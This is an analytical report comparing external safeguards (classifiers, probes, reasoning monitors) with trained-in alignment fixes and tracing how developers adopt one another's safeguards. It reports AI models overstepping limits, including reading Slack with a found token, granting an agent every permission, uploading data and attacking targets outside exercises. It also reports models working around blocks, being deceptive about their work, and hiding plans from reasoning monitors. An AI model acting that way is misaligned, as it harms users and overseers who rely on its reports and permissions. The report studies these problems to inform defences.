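Probes, the cheapest safeguards to run, are therefore available mainly to those who hold the model's weights. A large developer can rebuild its probes for every release and spread the work over millions of conversations. A business that uses models from three providers would need each provider to build and run its own probe. It could instead put one text classifier in front of all three models, though this costs more per conversation.

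## Whether misuse defenses are external and alignment fixes trained in

Even if external safeguards spread easily, misuse defenses would have no advantage if developers used the same mix of safeguards against misuse and misalignment. The argument therefore holds only if companies currently counter misuse mostly from outside the model and misalignment mostly by training. GPT-6 Astra is a good test of this premise because OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes both external and trained safeguards against both problems. The table gives an example of each combination and what another developer would have to do to use it, assuming OpenAI was willing to share it.

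| | External safeguard | Trained-in fix |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | Classifiers that make harmful help harder to get. Adjust those that read text, and rebuild any activation probes. | Training to refuse harmful requests, even disguised ones. Rebuild it, with copied or new examples. |
| Misalignment | A monitor that reads Astra's reasoning and actions whenever it uses tools. Adjust it, after testing how much the new model's reasoning reveals. | Training on examples of how OpenAI's written rules for its models apply in practice. Copy the rules, and rebuild the fix. |

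Both kinds of safeguard are used against both misuse and misalignment, so the premise can only be about which kind contributes more to each defense. In Anthropic's tests of misuse, classifiers stopped most of the attacks that got past safety training. For misalignment, OpenAI treats monitoring as an extra layer and writes that "there is no substitute" for the model's own alignment. The premise fits both companies fairly well, though training also helps considerably against outside attackers. In OpenAI's own tests, training Astra against an automated attacker raised its resistance to prompt injection from 96.23% to 99.79%.

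### Why content filters suit misuse

A classifier works best when the text itself is harmful. Instructions for making a nerve agent are dangerous whoever receives them, so a company can describe them in a policy and train a classifier to recognize them. The classifier can do this without information about why the person asked or what the guarded model was trying to do.

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, one of its outside partners sent the model single requests for help with planning cyberattacks, developing exploits and evading defenses. Fable 5 complied with none of the harmful requests, even when the partner used any of 30 public jailbreak techniques. Anthropic also reported that the classifiers kept the model from making any progress on longer hacking tasks, but nobody tried to get past the classifiers in that test.

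Filters have more trouble with knowledge that has both good and bad uses. Anthropic gives the example of adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to deliver gene therapies. Its Mythos-class models were better than specialized protein models at predicting how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus's shell. A gene therapy researcher and someone designing a dangerous virus might ask the same question in the same words, so a filter can't always identify misuse from the text alone.

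However, a company can often settle this outside the conversation. Anthropic planned to lift the biology filters for approved researchers, which would let it check each customer once instead of judging every question. It also began keeping all traffic to these models for 30 days, partly to detect attacks spread over many requests.

### Why they suit misalignment less

Misaligned actions are often ordinary actions that nobody authorized. To look for them, OpenAI took 54,218 past coding tasks from its employees, removed the last turn of each conversation, and had Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each write a new one. Another model simulated the software tools, and a monitor graded the results.

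In one task, the user asked Astra to find out why a system was sending duplicate notifications. Astra found a service's access token and used it to read Slack messages, although nothing in the conversation explicitly allowed this. In another, the user wanted a helper that would run hourly and repair failing code checks. Astra gave the helper every permission available in the connected chat, source-code and task systems, and turned off approval for individual actions.

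An engineer with permission might do either of these things in normal work. A filter that blocked every use of an access token would make a coding agent nearly useless, and one that allowed every use would miss the first case. Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* describes a similar incident, in which a model uploaded a file of research data to the internet so it could cite the file in its answer. The same upload would have been fine if the user had asked for it.

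Serious cases are also rare, so false alarms can easily outnumber them. OpenAI's monitor flagged 34 of Astra's tasks (0.063%) and 73 of Sol's (0.135%) as serious. A filter that wrongly flagged 0.1% of the tasks would raise about 54 false alarms, more than the 34 serious flags for Astra.

Written instructions can supply some of the missing information about what the user allows. OpenAI tested its models on deliberately ambiguous office tasks, with and without a confirmation policy, which lists when the model must stop and ask. The policy reduced the rate of misaligned outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for Sol, and by more than half for two other GPT-5.6 models. Astra's rate fell only from 3.4% to 3.0%, because it was already much lower without the policy. Another developer could copy such a policy in minutes, but it helps only if the model has learned to follow it, as OpenAI trained Astra to do.

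The UK's AI Security Institute found a similar effect in simulated hacking exercises. Astra attacked targets outside the exercise in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they more explicitly ruled it out. Astra often suspected that the exercises were simulations, so these rates may not carry over to real work.

Blocking a misaligned action also leaves the model just as inclined to attempt it. In Codex, a second model can block commands it considers unsafe. When OpenAI tested how models respond to such a block, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around it in 5% of runs, while Astra never did. When the barrier was part of the working environment, such as a message denying access, Sol looked for a way around it in 64% of runs and Astra in 19%. OpenAI ran these tests without its other safeguards, and the tests with environment barriers mostly involved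 low stakes. But both models faced the same barriers, so the difference came from the models.

A person whose request is blocked may try again too, but the company can close that person's account. It can remove a misaligned model only by withdrawing the product, which is roughly what OpenAI did with its next model. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, a commentary by blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the Wall Street Journal's report that GPT-6.1 Astra was more deceptive than Astra about what it had done and more often acted without permission. OpenAI already had a monitoring system, but it cancelled the release rather than rely on that system to contain the problem. The company hopes to use the same base model for further reinforcement learning, so it is looking for a fix in training.

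### The same alignment behind different filters

Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 are two products built on the same weights. In June 2026, after testing Mythos 5 for misaligned behavior, Anthropic wrote that Fable 5's "level of alignment will be similar" because the underlying model is the same. Adding or removing classifiers changed how easily customers could misuse the model, but Anthropic saw no reason to think it had changed the model's alignment.

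This is an inference from the shared weights, though a strong one, and it applies only to the model behind the filters. Anthropic counts cooperation with misuse as misaligned behavior, and Fable 5's classifiers prevent much of that cooperation before it reaches a customer.

The filters might also stop some misaligned actions that no customer asked for. If Fable 5 began breaking into a computer system on its own, the cybersecurity classifiers could block it just as they would if a user had requested the attack. OpenAI likewise says it strengthened Astra's protections against harmful cyber actions "whether that's due to misuse or misalignment". A content filter can catch misaligned actions that would be dangerous no matter who wanted them, such as the attack on Hugging Face, but it would probably have missed the Slack messages and the uploaded file.

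### Monitors that read reasoning and actions

OpenAI built an external monitor for Astra specifically to address misalignment, a clear exception to the premise that alignment fixes are trained in. The monitor reads the model's written reasoning (its chain of thought), its actions and their results, and flags signs of deception or unauthorized behavior. When Astra works inside OpenAI, the monitor can alert people who can stop the task.

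OpenAI usually combines monitoring with training. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how a model built for very long tasks took unwanted actions during internal use. The company paused access, then improved the model's alignment and began monitoring whole sequences of its actions before letting some employees use it again.

The balance also changes as a model is developed. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company relies more on monitoring and sandboxing (isolating the model from other systems) during training, when it is less sure of the model's alignment. Alignment and system-level controls become more important as the model gets wider access. The premise that misalignment fixes are mostly trained in therefore fits finished products better than models still in training.

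A monitor that reads text should be fairly easy to connect to another company's model. OpenAI tested monitors that read only the reasoning, only the actions, or both. It concluded that actions alone would reveal many severe forms of misalignment, because highly destructive actions are obvious.

Subtler problems are harder to detect from actions. If a model deliberately did poor work on AI safety research, the result could look like an honest mistake, and the model's reasoning might be the only evidence of intent. A developer who moves a monitor to a new model could therefore have some confidence that it will still recognize destructive actions, but whether it recognizes bad intentions depends on how openly the new model reasons.

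### How training affects the monitor

Monitorability is how well a monitor can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. It depends partly on what the developer rewards in reinforcement learning.

Suppose a model writes in its reasoning that it plans to cheat on a programming test, then does so. If the grading program also reads the reasoning and lowers the score because of the plan, the model can earn a better score by cheating less or by no longer mentioning its plan. Leaving out the plan makes the reasoning look better to a monitor but doesn't make the model safer. If the grading program doesn't read the reasoning, training puts no direct pressure on the model to hide its plan.

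OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, 2026, proposes requiring developers to document their safety measures before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The guidelines advise keeping the model's reasoning hidden from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, but this rule also protects the monitors OpenAI uses after release.

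OpenAI found that graders had seen the reasoning of recent models during some of their training. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis that this probably didn't do much damage to monitorability.

Even a developer that follows the rule can end up with a model that is harder to monitor. In March 2026, OpenAI described models' reasoning as "generally interpretable and easy to monitor". By September, it had reported a substantial decrease in monitorability for Astra. Astra's reasoning is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol's to contain evidence of misbehavior. Astra also has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and can do many more tasks without writing any. OpenAI is "fairly confident" that significant direct grading of the reasoning didn't cause the decrease. Astra's control over its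 reasoning grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI is still investigating why.

Other parts of the training pipeline matter too. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* had already warned that monitorability might be fragile to changes in training methods, data and scale. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026), Pachocki and colleagues studied two indirect signs of poor monitorability, which are how much a model can do without written reasoning and how much control it has over its reasoning. They found that a base model that is better at predicting text, or some changes of architecture, let models do more without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its reasoning. The team calls these signs imperfect but expects more intelligent models to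 be harder to monitor.

Astra's architecture worried some safety researchers as soon as the model came out. It uses looped Transformers, which pass information through the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing any text. According to Fortune (2026), several experts were less concerned about Astra itself than about other companies extending the design until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI is quite confident that the architecture didn't cause Astra's greater control over its reasoning. But a company that adopted OpenAI's monitor along with a more opaque architecture could lose much of the monitor's benefit.

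OpenAI's most worrying results come largely from tests in which it told Astra to evade monitoring, and the company considers Astra better aligned than Sol overall. But some of the evidence for better alignment comes from the simulation of coding tasks, where OpenAI judged misalignment from each model's chain of thought, so less revealing reasoning could account for part of Astra's lower flag rate. Tests that score only actions or outcomes, such as the office tasks, avoid this problem.

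Developers can share tests for monitorability more easily than monitorability itself. In April 2026, OpenAI released datasets and code so that other developers could measure their own models, although some of its tests use private data. Before relying on a borrowed monitor, a developer could run the public tests on its own model. If the model did badly, the developer would probably have to change the model's training, not just reword the monitor's instructions.

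### Removing dangerous knowledge from the training data

A developer can also defend against misuse by removing hazardous documents from the pre-training data. This defense is in the weights from the start, so it is another exception to the premise that misuse defenses are external.

Whether a defense is external or trained in matters most for open-weight models. Anyone who downloads the weights can run the model without the developer's classifiers, monitors or account bans. Only the defenses built into the weights remain, and further training can easily undo refusal training and most unlearning.

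*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien et al., 2025) argues that filtering the pre-training data makes open-weight models more resistant to this kind of tampering. This is probably because the model has no hidden knowledge to recover, so an attacker has to find suitable material and teach the model that knowledge from scratch. Later work has built on this stability. For example, Shang and colleagues used a Deep Ignorance model as the teacher for Zephyr.

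Filtering training data can't stop a model from using dangerous information it gets after training. A user could paste a hazardous paper into the prompt, or an agent could find one online. A company that runs the model itself can check for this with an external filter, but a company that has published the weights can't require anyone to use one.

Very capable models may also work out some of what the filter removed. Anthropic's Mythos-class models made their predictions about virus shells without explicit training for that task. This wasn't a test of data filtering, and the training data may have contained much relevant biology. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that removing the most dangerous documents will always remove the ability.

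Filtering training data also withholds the knowledge from every user. Anthropic can switch off Fable 5's biology classifiers for a vaccine researcher, but that wouldn't help if the biology had been left out of the training data. To give the researcher that knowledge and still withhold it from other users, Anthropic would have to train a second model or teach the missing material to a separate copy.

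Filtering the pre-training data is the most expensive defense for another developer to adopt, because the developer can't apply it to a finished model and has to repeat pre-training. The filter itself is much easier to share, because it takes only documents as input. OpenAI's *o1 system card* from 2024 describes using the company's moderation service and safety classifiers to keep harmful and sensitive material out of training data. The same kind of text classifier can therefore check a chatbot's answers or help filter the next chatbot's training data.

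### Layer or type of risk

Data filtering and action monitors let us separate the effect of a safeguard's layer from that of the risk it addresses. Data filtering prevents misuse, but it is hard to move to another model because the developer has to repeat pre-training to get the benefit. Action monitors address misalignment, yet a developer could connect one to a finished model and start testing it the same day. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the type of risk decided how easily a defense moves between models.

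The claim about spread therefore holds better when it compares external safeguards with trained-in fixes than when it compares misuse with misalignment. External safeguards still differ in how much work another developer must do to adopt them, and that work increases as a safeguard's input depends more on the guarded model's training. Opening prompts don't depend on the guarded model, answers and actions vary with it, and reasoning and activations vary even more.

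Misuse defenses therefore still have an advantage among external safeguards, though a smaller one, because some of them need only the user's request. A company that switched to another developer's model could probably keep its prompt filter and adjust the threshold. It would have to test whether its misalignment monitor could still detect bad intentions in the new model. If the model's reasoning revealed too little, only its developer could change the training.

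## What developers have taken over from one another

A company that can keep its prompt filter when it changes models could in principle also give the filter to a competitor. Anthropic offered something similar in August 2025, when it announced a classifier for conversations about nuclear weapons and promised to share its approach with the industry.

### The nuclear classifier

In April 2024, Anthropic began working with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. The agency's staff spent a year red-teaming Claude in a secure environment, then gave Anthropic a list of risk indicators that help separate conversations about developing weapons from conversations about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. The agency wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's staff could see, and Anthropic turned it into a classifier.

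Because NNSA couldn't share its secrets and Anthropic couldn't share its users' conversations, they tested the classifier on artificial prompts, which Anthropic generated from examples the agency supplied. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 of these prompts. NNSA checked the classifier's labels against the correct ones. The classifier flagged 94.8% of the harmful prompts and none of the harmless ones.

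The nuclear classifier raised no false alarms in the test, but the test was too small to show that its false-alarm rate is very low. Anthropic reports that 96.2% of all verdicts were right, and the other 3.8% were all harmful prompts that the classifier missed. Since it missed 5.2% of the harmful prompts, about 73% of the test must have been harmful (3.8 divided by 5.2). In a test of 300 prompts, that leaves only about 80 harmless ones. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.6% of harmless prompts would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of those 80. Anthropic's newer Constitutional Classifiers had to keep false alarms to 0.1% on ordinary conversations, and a test of this size can't show whether the nuclear classifier comes close to that rate.

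Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* reported that Anthropic first ran the classifier on a limited share of Claude conversations. When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some people who were only discussing those events. Anthropic caught these mistakes by summarizing several flagged conversations together, which supplied the missing context. The classifier also flagged harmful test prompts from Anthropic's red team, who didn't know it was running.

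An Anthropic spokesperson told FedScoop that other companies could easily implement the classifier. But Anthropic offered its approach as a blueprint for building similar safeguards "in partnership with NNSA", so another developer would have to build its own version. It would need access to the indicators, which belong to the government, and its own way of checking the results without exchanging secrets. Anthropic said bridging the gap between a security agency and a private company was the hardest part of the project, harder than the technical work. A second company could start from Anthropic's solution to that problem.

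### Sharing through the Frontier Model Forum

Anthropic planned to share the classifier through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Forum's *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) lists board members from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It lists none from xAI or the Chinese laboratories, so sharing through the Forum wouldn't automatically have reached them.

In March 2025, the member companies of the Frontier Model Forum signed an agreement to exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities. This is mostly information about attacks and dangers, although members have exchanged some defenses too. The Forum's *Progress Update* from February 2026 mentions collections of jailbreaks and "enhanced safety protocols" but doesn't name any classifier. A developer can use a collection of jailbreaks to train a filter or the model itself.

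No other company appears to have said publicly that it adopted the nuclear classifier. Among the Frontier Model Forum's publications, *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (January 30, 2026) comes closest to reporting such an adoption. It lists classifiers that flag keywords as one possible safeguard and links to Anthropic's work, but names nobody else who uses one. As of September 2026, none of the titles in the Forum's *Publications* mentioned the classifier or its adoption.

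Companies may have adopted it privately. The Frontier Model Forum releases nuclear-related information only after experts have reviewed it, because publishing it could help an attacker, according to the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream*. The Forum's director, Meserole (2026), told US legislators that members have a private channel for sharing information. The public record is therefore good evidence that no company has announced adopting it, but weaker evidence that no company has done so.

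OpenAI, at least, had other priorities. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* states that the company builds safeguards "principally" against biological and chemical threats. It argues that a working nuclear weapon requires classified expertise, specialized equipment and fissile material, and that a company can't fully study the risk outside a classified setting. OpenAI was still developing its account of how an AI model might contribute to a nuclear or radiological attack. It already had a connection to the NNSA, having put its reasoning models on a supercomputer at Los Alamos, where researchers from the NNSA laboratories share them.

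Experts who advised the Forum had similar doubts about where the danger lies. They were most concerned about someone stealing nuclear material or sabotaging a plant, and considered access to the material a bigger obstacle for an attacker than knowledge. Anthropic's classifier screens for conversations about weapons development, so on this view it addresses the less important part of the problem. A competitor could have understood the method and still decided that other work was more urgent.

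The Forum's members have had more visible success agreeing on how to measure attacks. In the Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats*, representatives of Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI endorsed a common way to score cybersecurity jailbreaks. The score combines what abilities a jailbreak unlocks, how broad they are, and how easy the technique is to use and to discover. A shared scale might have helped Anthropic and the US government judge how serious Amazon's way around Fable 5's safeguards was. Each company still decides for itself how to stop the attacks.

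### Eight safeguards and who used them next

One case can't settle whether external safeguards spread faster, so this section compares several of each kind. Two of the trained-in methods haven't been discussed yet in this report. Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI published in December 2024, trains a model to recall the company's written safety rules and reason about them before answering. In inoculation prompting, developers ask the model for the unwanted behavior during training, for example by telling it that cheating on a programming test is fine in this exercise. This makes the model less likely to learn cheating as a general habit. Two research groups, one of which included Anthropic staff, published the method in October 2025, and Anthropic soon began using it to train Claude.

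Nvidia was probably the next developer after Meta to use a guard model. In early 2024, it fine-tuned Meta's Llama Guard on its own data and released the result as Aegis-Guard.

| Safeguard | First published | Next developer known to use it | Delay | How it moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **External** | | | | |
| Nuclear classifier | Anthropic with NNSA, August 2025 | None known | More than 13 months so far | Unknown |
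| Two-stage classifiers | OpenAI, July 2025 | DeepSeek, September 2025 | 2 months | Rebuilt, perhaps independently |
| Activation probes in products | Anthropic and Google, January 2026 | OpenAI, with GPT-5.6 | Under 8 months | Rebuilt |
| Open guard models | Meta, December 2023 | Nvidia, April 2024 | 4 months | Adjusted |
| **Trained in** | | | | |
| Deliberative alignment | OpenAI, December 2024 | Unknown; possibly Meta, April 2026 | 16 months if Meta counts | Unknown |
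| Inoculation prompting | Two groups, one with Anthropic staff, October 2025 | None known besides Anthropic | Unknown | Unknown |
| Filtering weapons knowledge from pre-training data | OpenAI, August 2024 | Anthropic, August 2025, in experiments | 12 months | Rebuilt |
| Published constitutions | Anthropic, May 2023 | OpenAI, May 2024 | 12 months | Rebuilt |

The entry for Meta is a guess. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) refers to advances in how its models reason about safety "from the ground up". That could mean deliberative alignment, something similar that Meta developed itself, or neither.

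Where delays can be measured, they are shorter for external safeguards, as expected from the argument about portability. But the sample is tiny, and the dates are those of publication. A company may have used a safeguard for a year before describing it, and DeepSeek's system was probably in operation before OpenAI described its own. Running a check that takes little compute on everything and sending the doubtful cases to a better judge is also an old engineering idea, so developers may not have taken it from one another. Anthropic and Google also developed their probes independently.

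Nvidia's case is the only one in the table in which a company built on another's finished component, which it could do because Meta had published the weights. In every other confirmed move, the company rebuilt the safeguard, and for a rebuild it matters much less whether the original was outside or inside the model. For example, OpenAI placed its Model Spec, the counterpart to Anthropic's constitution, in the public domain in 2025. A rival may copy the text but would still have to train a model to follow it.

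### Why trained-in fixes may spread unseen

The table probably makes trained-in fixes look slower to spread than they are. Three of the four external safeguards in the table have a confirmed second user, compared with two of the four trained-in fixes, but some of that difference may come from what companies choose to publish. Customers notice when a classifier blocks their questions, so the company has to tell them why, and it may also want regulators to know that the classifier exists. Outsiders generally can't tell which training method taught a model to refuse, and a company that borrowed the method from a competitor gains little by announcing it.

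The history of post-training suggests that a successful method can spread widely. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind published an influential version of reinforcement learning from human feedback in 2017, and it became the standard way to fine-tune chat models. Stanford researchers introduced direct preference optimization in May 2023, and within a year Meta had used it in training Llama 3. Developers use both methods to make models more helpful as well as safer, so they had a commercial reason to adopt them that they wouldn't have for a narrow fix against deception.

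Counting announcements could also exaggerate how common external safeguards are across the industry, which includes many smaller developers who publish very little. The classifiers we know about belong to companies that publish safety frameworks and long system cards, and these companies are probably the most willing to pay for classifiers.

### Who runs classifiers now

OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI and DeepSeek have all described protection outside the model, in very different amounts of detail.

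OpenAI monitors its models after launch with tools that include classifiers, automated detection, human review and investigations. In July 2025, OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent* system card said the company would treat the product as highly capable in biology and chemistry, although it lacked definitive evidence that the model could help a beginner cause severe harm. This decision activated safeguards that included a fast topic classifier followed by a slower reasoning model. OpenAI also reports how its models perform without such safeguards. For example, its *GPT-5.4 Thinking* system card estimates that 99.9534% of the model's outputs would comply with the harassment policy even without any other safety intervention.

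Google uses activation probes to detect cyberattack requests in public versions of Gemini. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) explains that the company's safety framework also covers nuclear information, but Google hasn't announced a nuclear classifier like Anthropic's.

Meta published the first widely used guard model, but it has been vaguer about the safeguards on its own recent products. In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta rated the model as high risk in some areas before mitigation and released it after "multi-layered mitigations" had reduced the remaining risk to moderate or lower. Those layers could include classifiers, refusal training and account restrictions, so the phrase alone doesn't show how much of the reduction came from external safeguards.

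xAI is more specific. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) describes input filters for requests involving biological and chemical weapons, self-harm and child sexual abuse material. The company trains them on a mixture of artificial and real traffic and has Grok generate attacks on them. This is broadly how Anthropic builds Constitutional Classifiers, but with production data, which Anthropic avoided. Nuclear weapons aren't among the examples that xAI gives, even though xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) counts nuclear threats among the risks of malicious use.

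xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the input filter refused almost all direct requests for restricted chemical and biological knowledge. Users' jailbreaks produced violations in at most 2% of chat tests, and xAI credits its safety training with much of the model's resistance to attack. The card also reports a 30% violation rate on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, and a 33% success rate for prompt injection. A filter that looks for questions about weapons would do little against an instruction hidden in a web page. xAI was also considering real-time safety monitoring. In August, its *Grok 4.6 Model Card* included chapters on capabilities and safeguards for both cybersecurity and biology.

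DeepSeek's 2025 paper in *Nature* on its reasoning model R1 gives an unusually clear account, for a Chinese laboratory, of the external risk-control system in the company's online service. The system checks users' messages against a list of keywords. If it finds a match, it sends the conversation to another model, DeepSeek-V3, with written instructions for judging the risk. DeepSeek rated the safety of R1 alone as moderate, about the same as a May 2024 version of GPT-4o, and rated R1 with the risk-control system higher. DeepSeek ran these tests itself, but Anthropic's tests showed the same pattern. Another operator could reproduce the system with little effort because the reviewing model needed only instructions.

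Alibaba publishes Qwen3Guard for others to use. That doesn't establish which classifiers it runs on its own chatbot.

The UK's AI Security Institute has tested how much protection such systems provide in practice. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* from December 2025 describes universal jailbreaks in every system the institute had tested, but the effort needed to find them varied enormously. For two models released six months apart, the time its experts needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. The institute didn't name the models, so the comparison can't be used to rank developers. But six months is too short for gradual improvement across the field to explain most of the gap, so someone must have chosen to put much more work into one system than into the other.

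### What a company gains or loses

If a well-known method can take years to reach some companies, the obstacle may be their incentives rather than the technique. The nuclear classifier fits this explanation quite well. Companies had a published outline for building one, and few customers would notice the filter because, according to Anthropic, nuclear conversations are rare. But a company that saw little danger in nuclear knowledge had no strong reason to go through a long collaboration with a weapons agency.

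Running costs matter more for classifiers that check all traffic, although probes have made the first check very cheap for companies that have the model's weights. A refusal trained into the model adds almost nothing to the cost of a conversation, so a company with thin margins might prefer retraining even if a classifier would be easier to install.

Blocking customers is a harder problem to solve, because a biologist who can't get an answer from one chatbot can ask another. The company with the strictest filter therefore risks losing business to its rivals. xAI has said that a model's refusal of routine biological work is as serious a risk as helping malicious users, because such refusals could slow the detection of outbreaks. Anthropic, by contrast, accepted many false alarms when it launched Fable 5. The two companies could use the same classifier and still disagree about where to set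 the threshold.

In *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly*, Herzog, Berke and colleagues (2026) argue that the industry has often stopped short of restricting its own commercially valuable models. They acknowledge that several companies recently added restrictions because they couldn't rule out that their models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. They want a standing forum where developers and outside security experts decide together which capabilities need limits.

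Developers have reason to keep secret the parts of a classifier that would be easiest to move, its written policy and attack examples, because an attacker could use them to work out what the filter detects. Anthropic withheld some details of its Constitutional Classifiers for this reason. The Forum says it wants to develop and share tools that are too sensitive to publish, and has already used its agreement to prepare guidance and test data on dual-use questions in biology and cybersecurity. Even private sharing must protect members' intellectual property and comply with antitrust law.

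### What the law requires

Legal duties could persuade a company to pay for safeguards it would otherwise leave out. OpenAI wrote its governance framework to satisfy California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice. The risks it covers include a model materially contributing to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage in a single incident. If a model's remaining risk is too high, OpenAI commits not to deploy it without further mitigation.

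The EU code favors neither kind of safeguard. Its examples of suitable measures include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, cleaning the training data, and fine-tuning the model to refuse. A developer can choose any combination that keeps the risk acceptable. The code may therefore speed up the spread of safeguards in general without giving classifiers much of an advantage, except that a company facing a deadline can usually install a classifier sooner than it can retrain a model.

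The law may still indirectly favor defenses against misuse, because companies have defined misuse risks more precisely. A company can more easily show that it has reduced a risk if it has already written down how much is too much. In OpenAI's framework, the levels for biological and chemical risk specify what kind of person the model could help and what that person could then do. The levels for loss of control, which includes misalignment, are mostly exploratory and may change substantially.

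The code is also voluntary. xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, and Meta declined to sign in 2025. Meta still assessed Muse Spark 1.1 under its own framework and applied mitigations before release. Companies that don't sign must comply with the EU's AI Act in some other way.

China's approach is more prescriptive. Its rules for public chatbots have made providers responsible for illegal content since August 2023, and a technical standard from 2024 calls for a list of at least 10,000 forbidden keywords. DeepSeek's keyword check looks much like what such a standard would produce. A filter is as easy to adapt for censorship as for safety, and the Chinese rules target political content as well as dangerous knowledge.

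### A layer that operators can leave off

Because an external classifier is separate from the model, whoever runs the model can add one or leave it off. Anthropic's customers can't remove Claude's filters themselves, but anyone who downloads a model's published weights can choose whether to use a classifier.

People who use DeepSeek's R1 on the company's website, for example, get the model behind the risk-control system. Anyone else can run the same weights without that system, with only the model's own protection, which DeepSeek itself considered moderate. DeepSeek recommends that operators add comparable controls. A hospital would have good reason to follow this advice, but DeepSeek can't make anyone do so, including people who download the model to misuse it.

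An open guard model has the same limitation. Meta can give away Llama Guard with its open chat models, and a responsible business can install both in an afternoon, but the chat models also run without it. If many businesses install the same guard model, an attack that gets past it in one product is likely to work in the others.

A fix trained into the weights comes with the model, so an operator who does nothing still gets it. Removing it takes deliberate effort, though careless fine-tuning sometimes removes it too. Having the fix by default helps a lot when the operator is merely busy or short of money. The businesses least likely to install a filter are probably also the least likely to retrain a model, so the developer's training may be the only safeguard they ever use.
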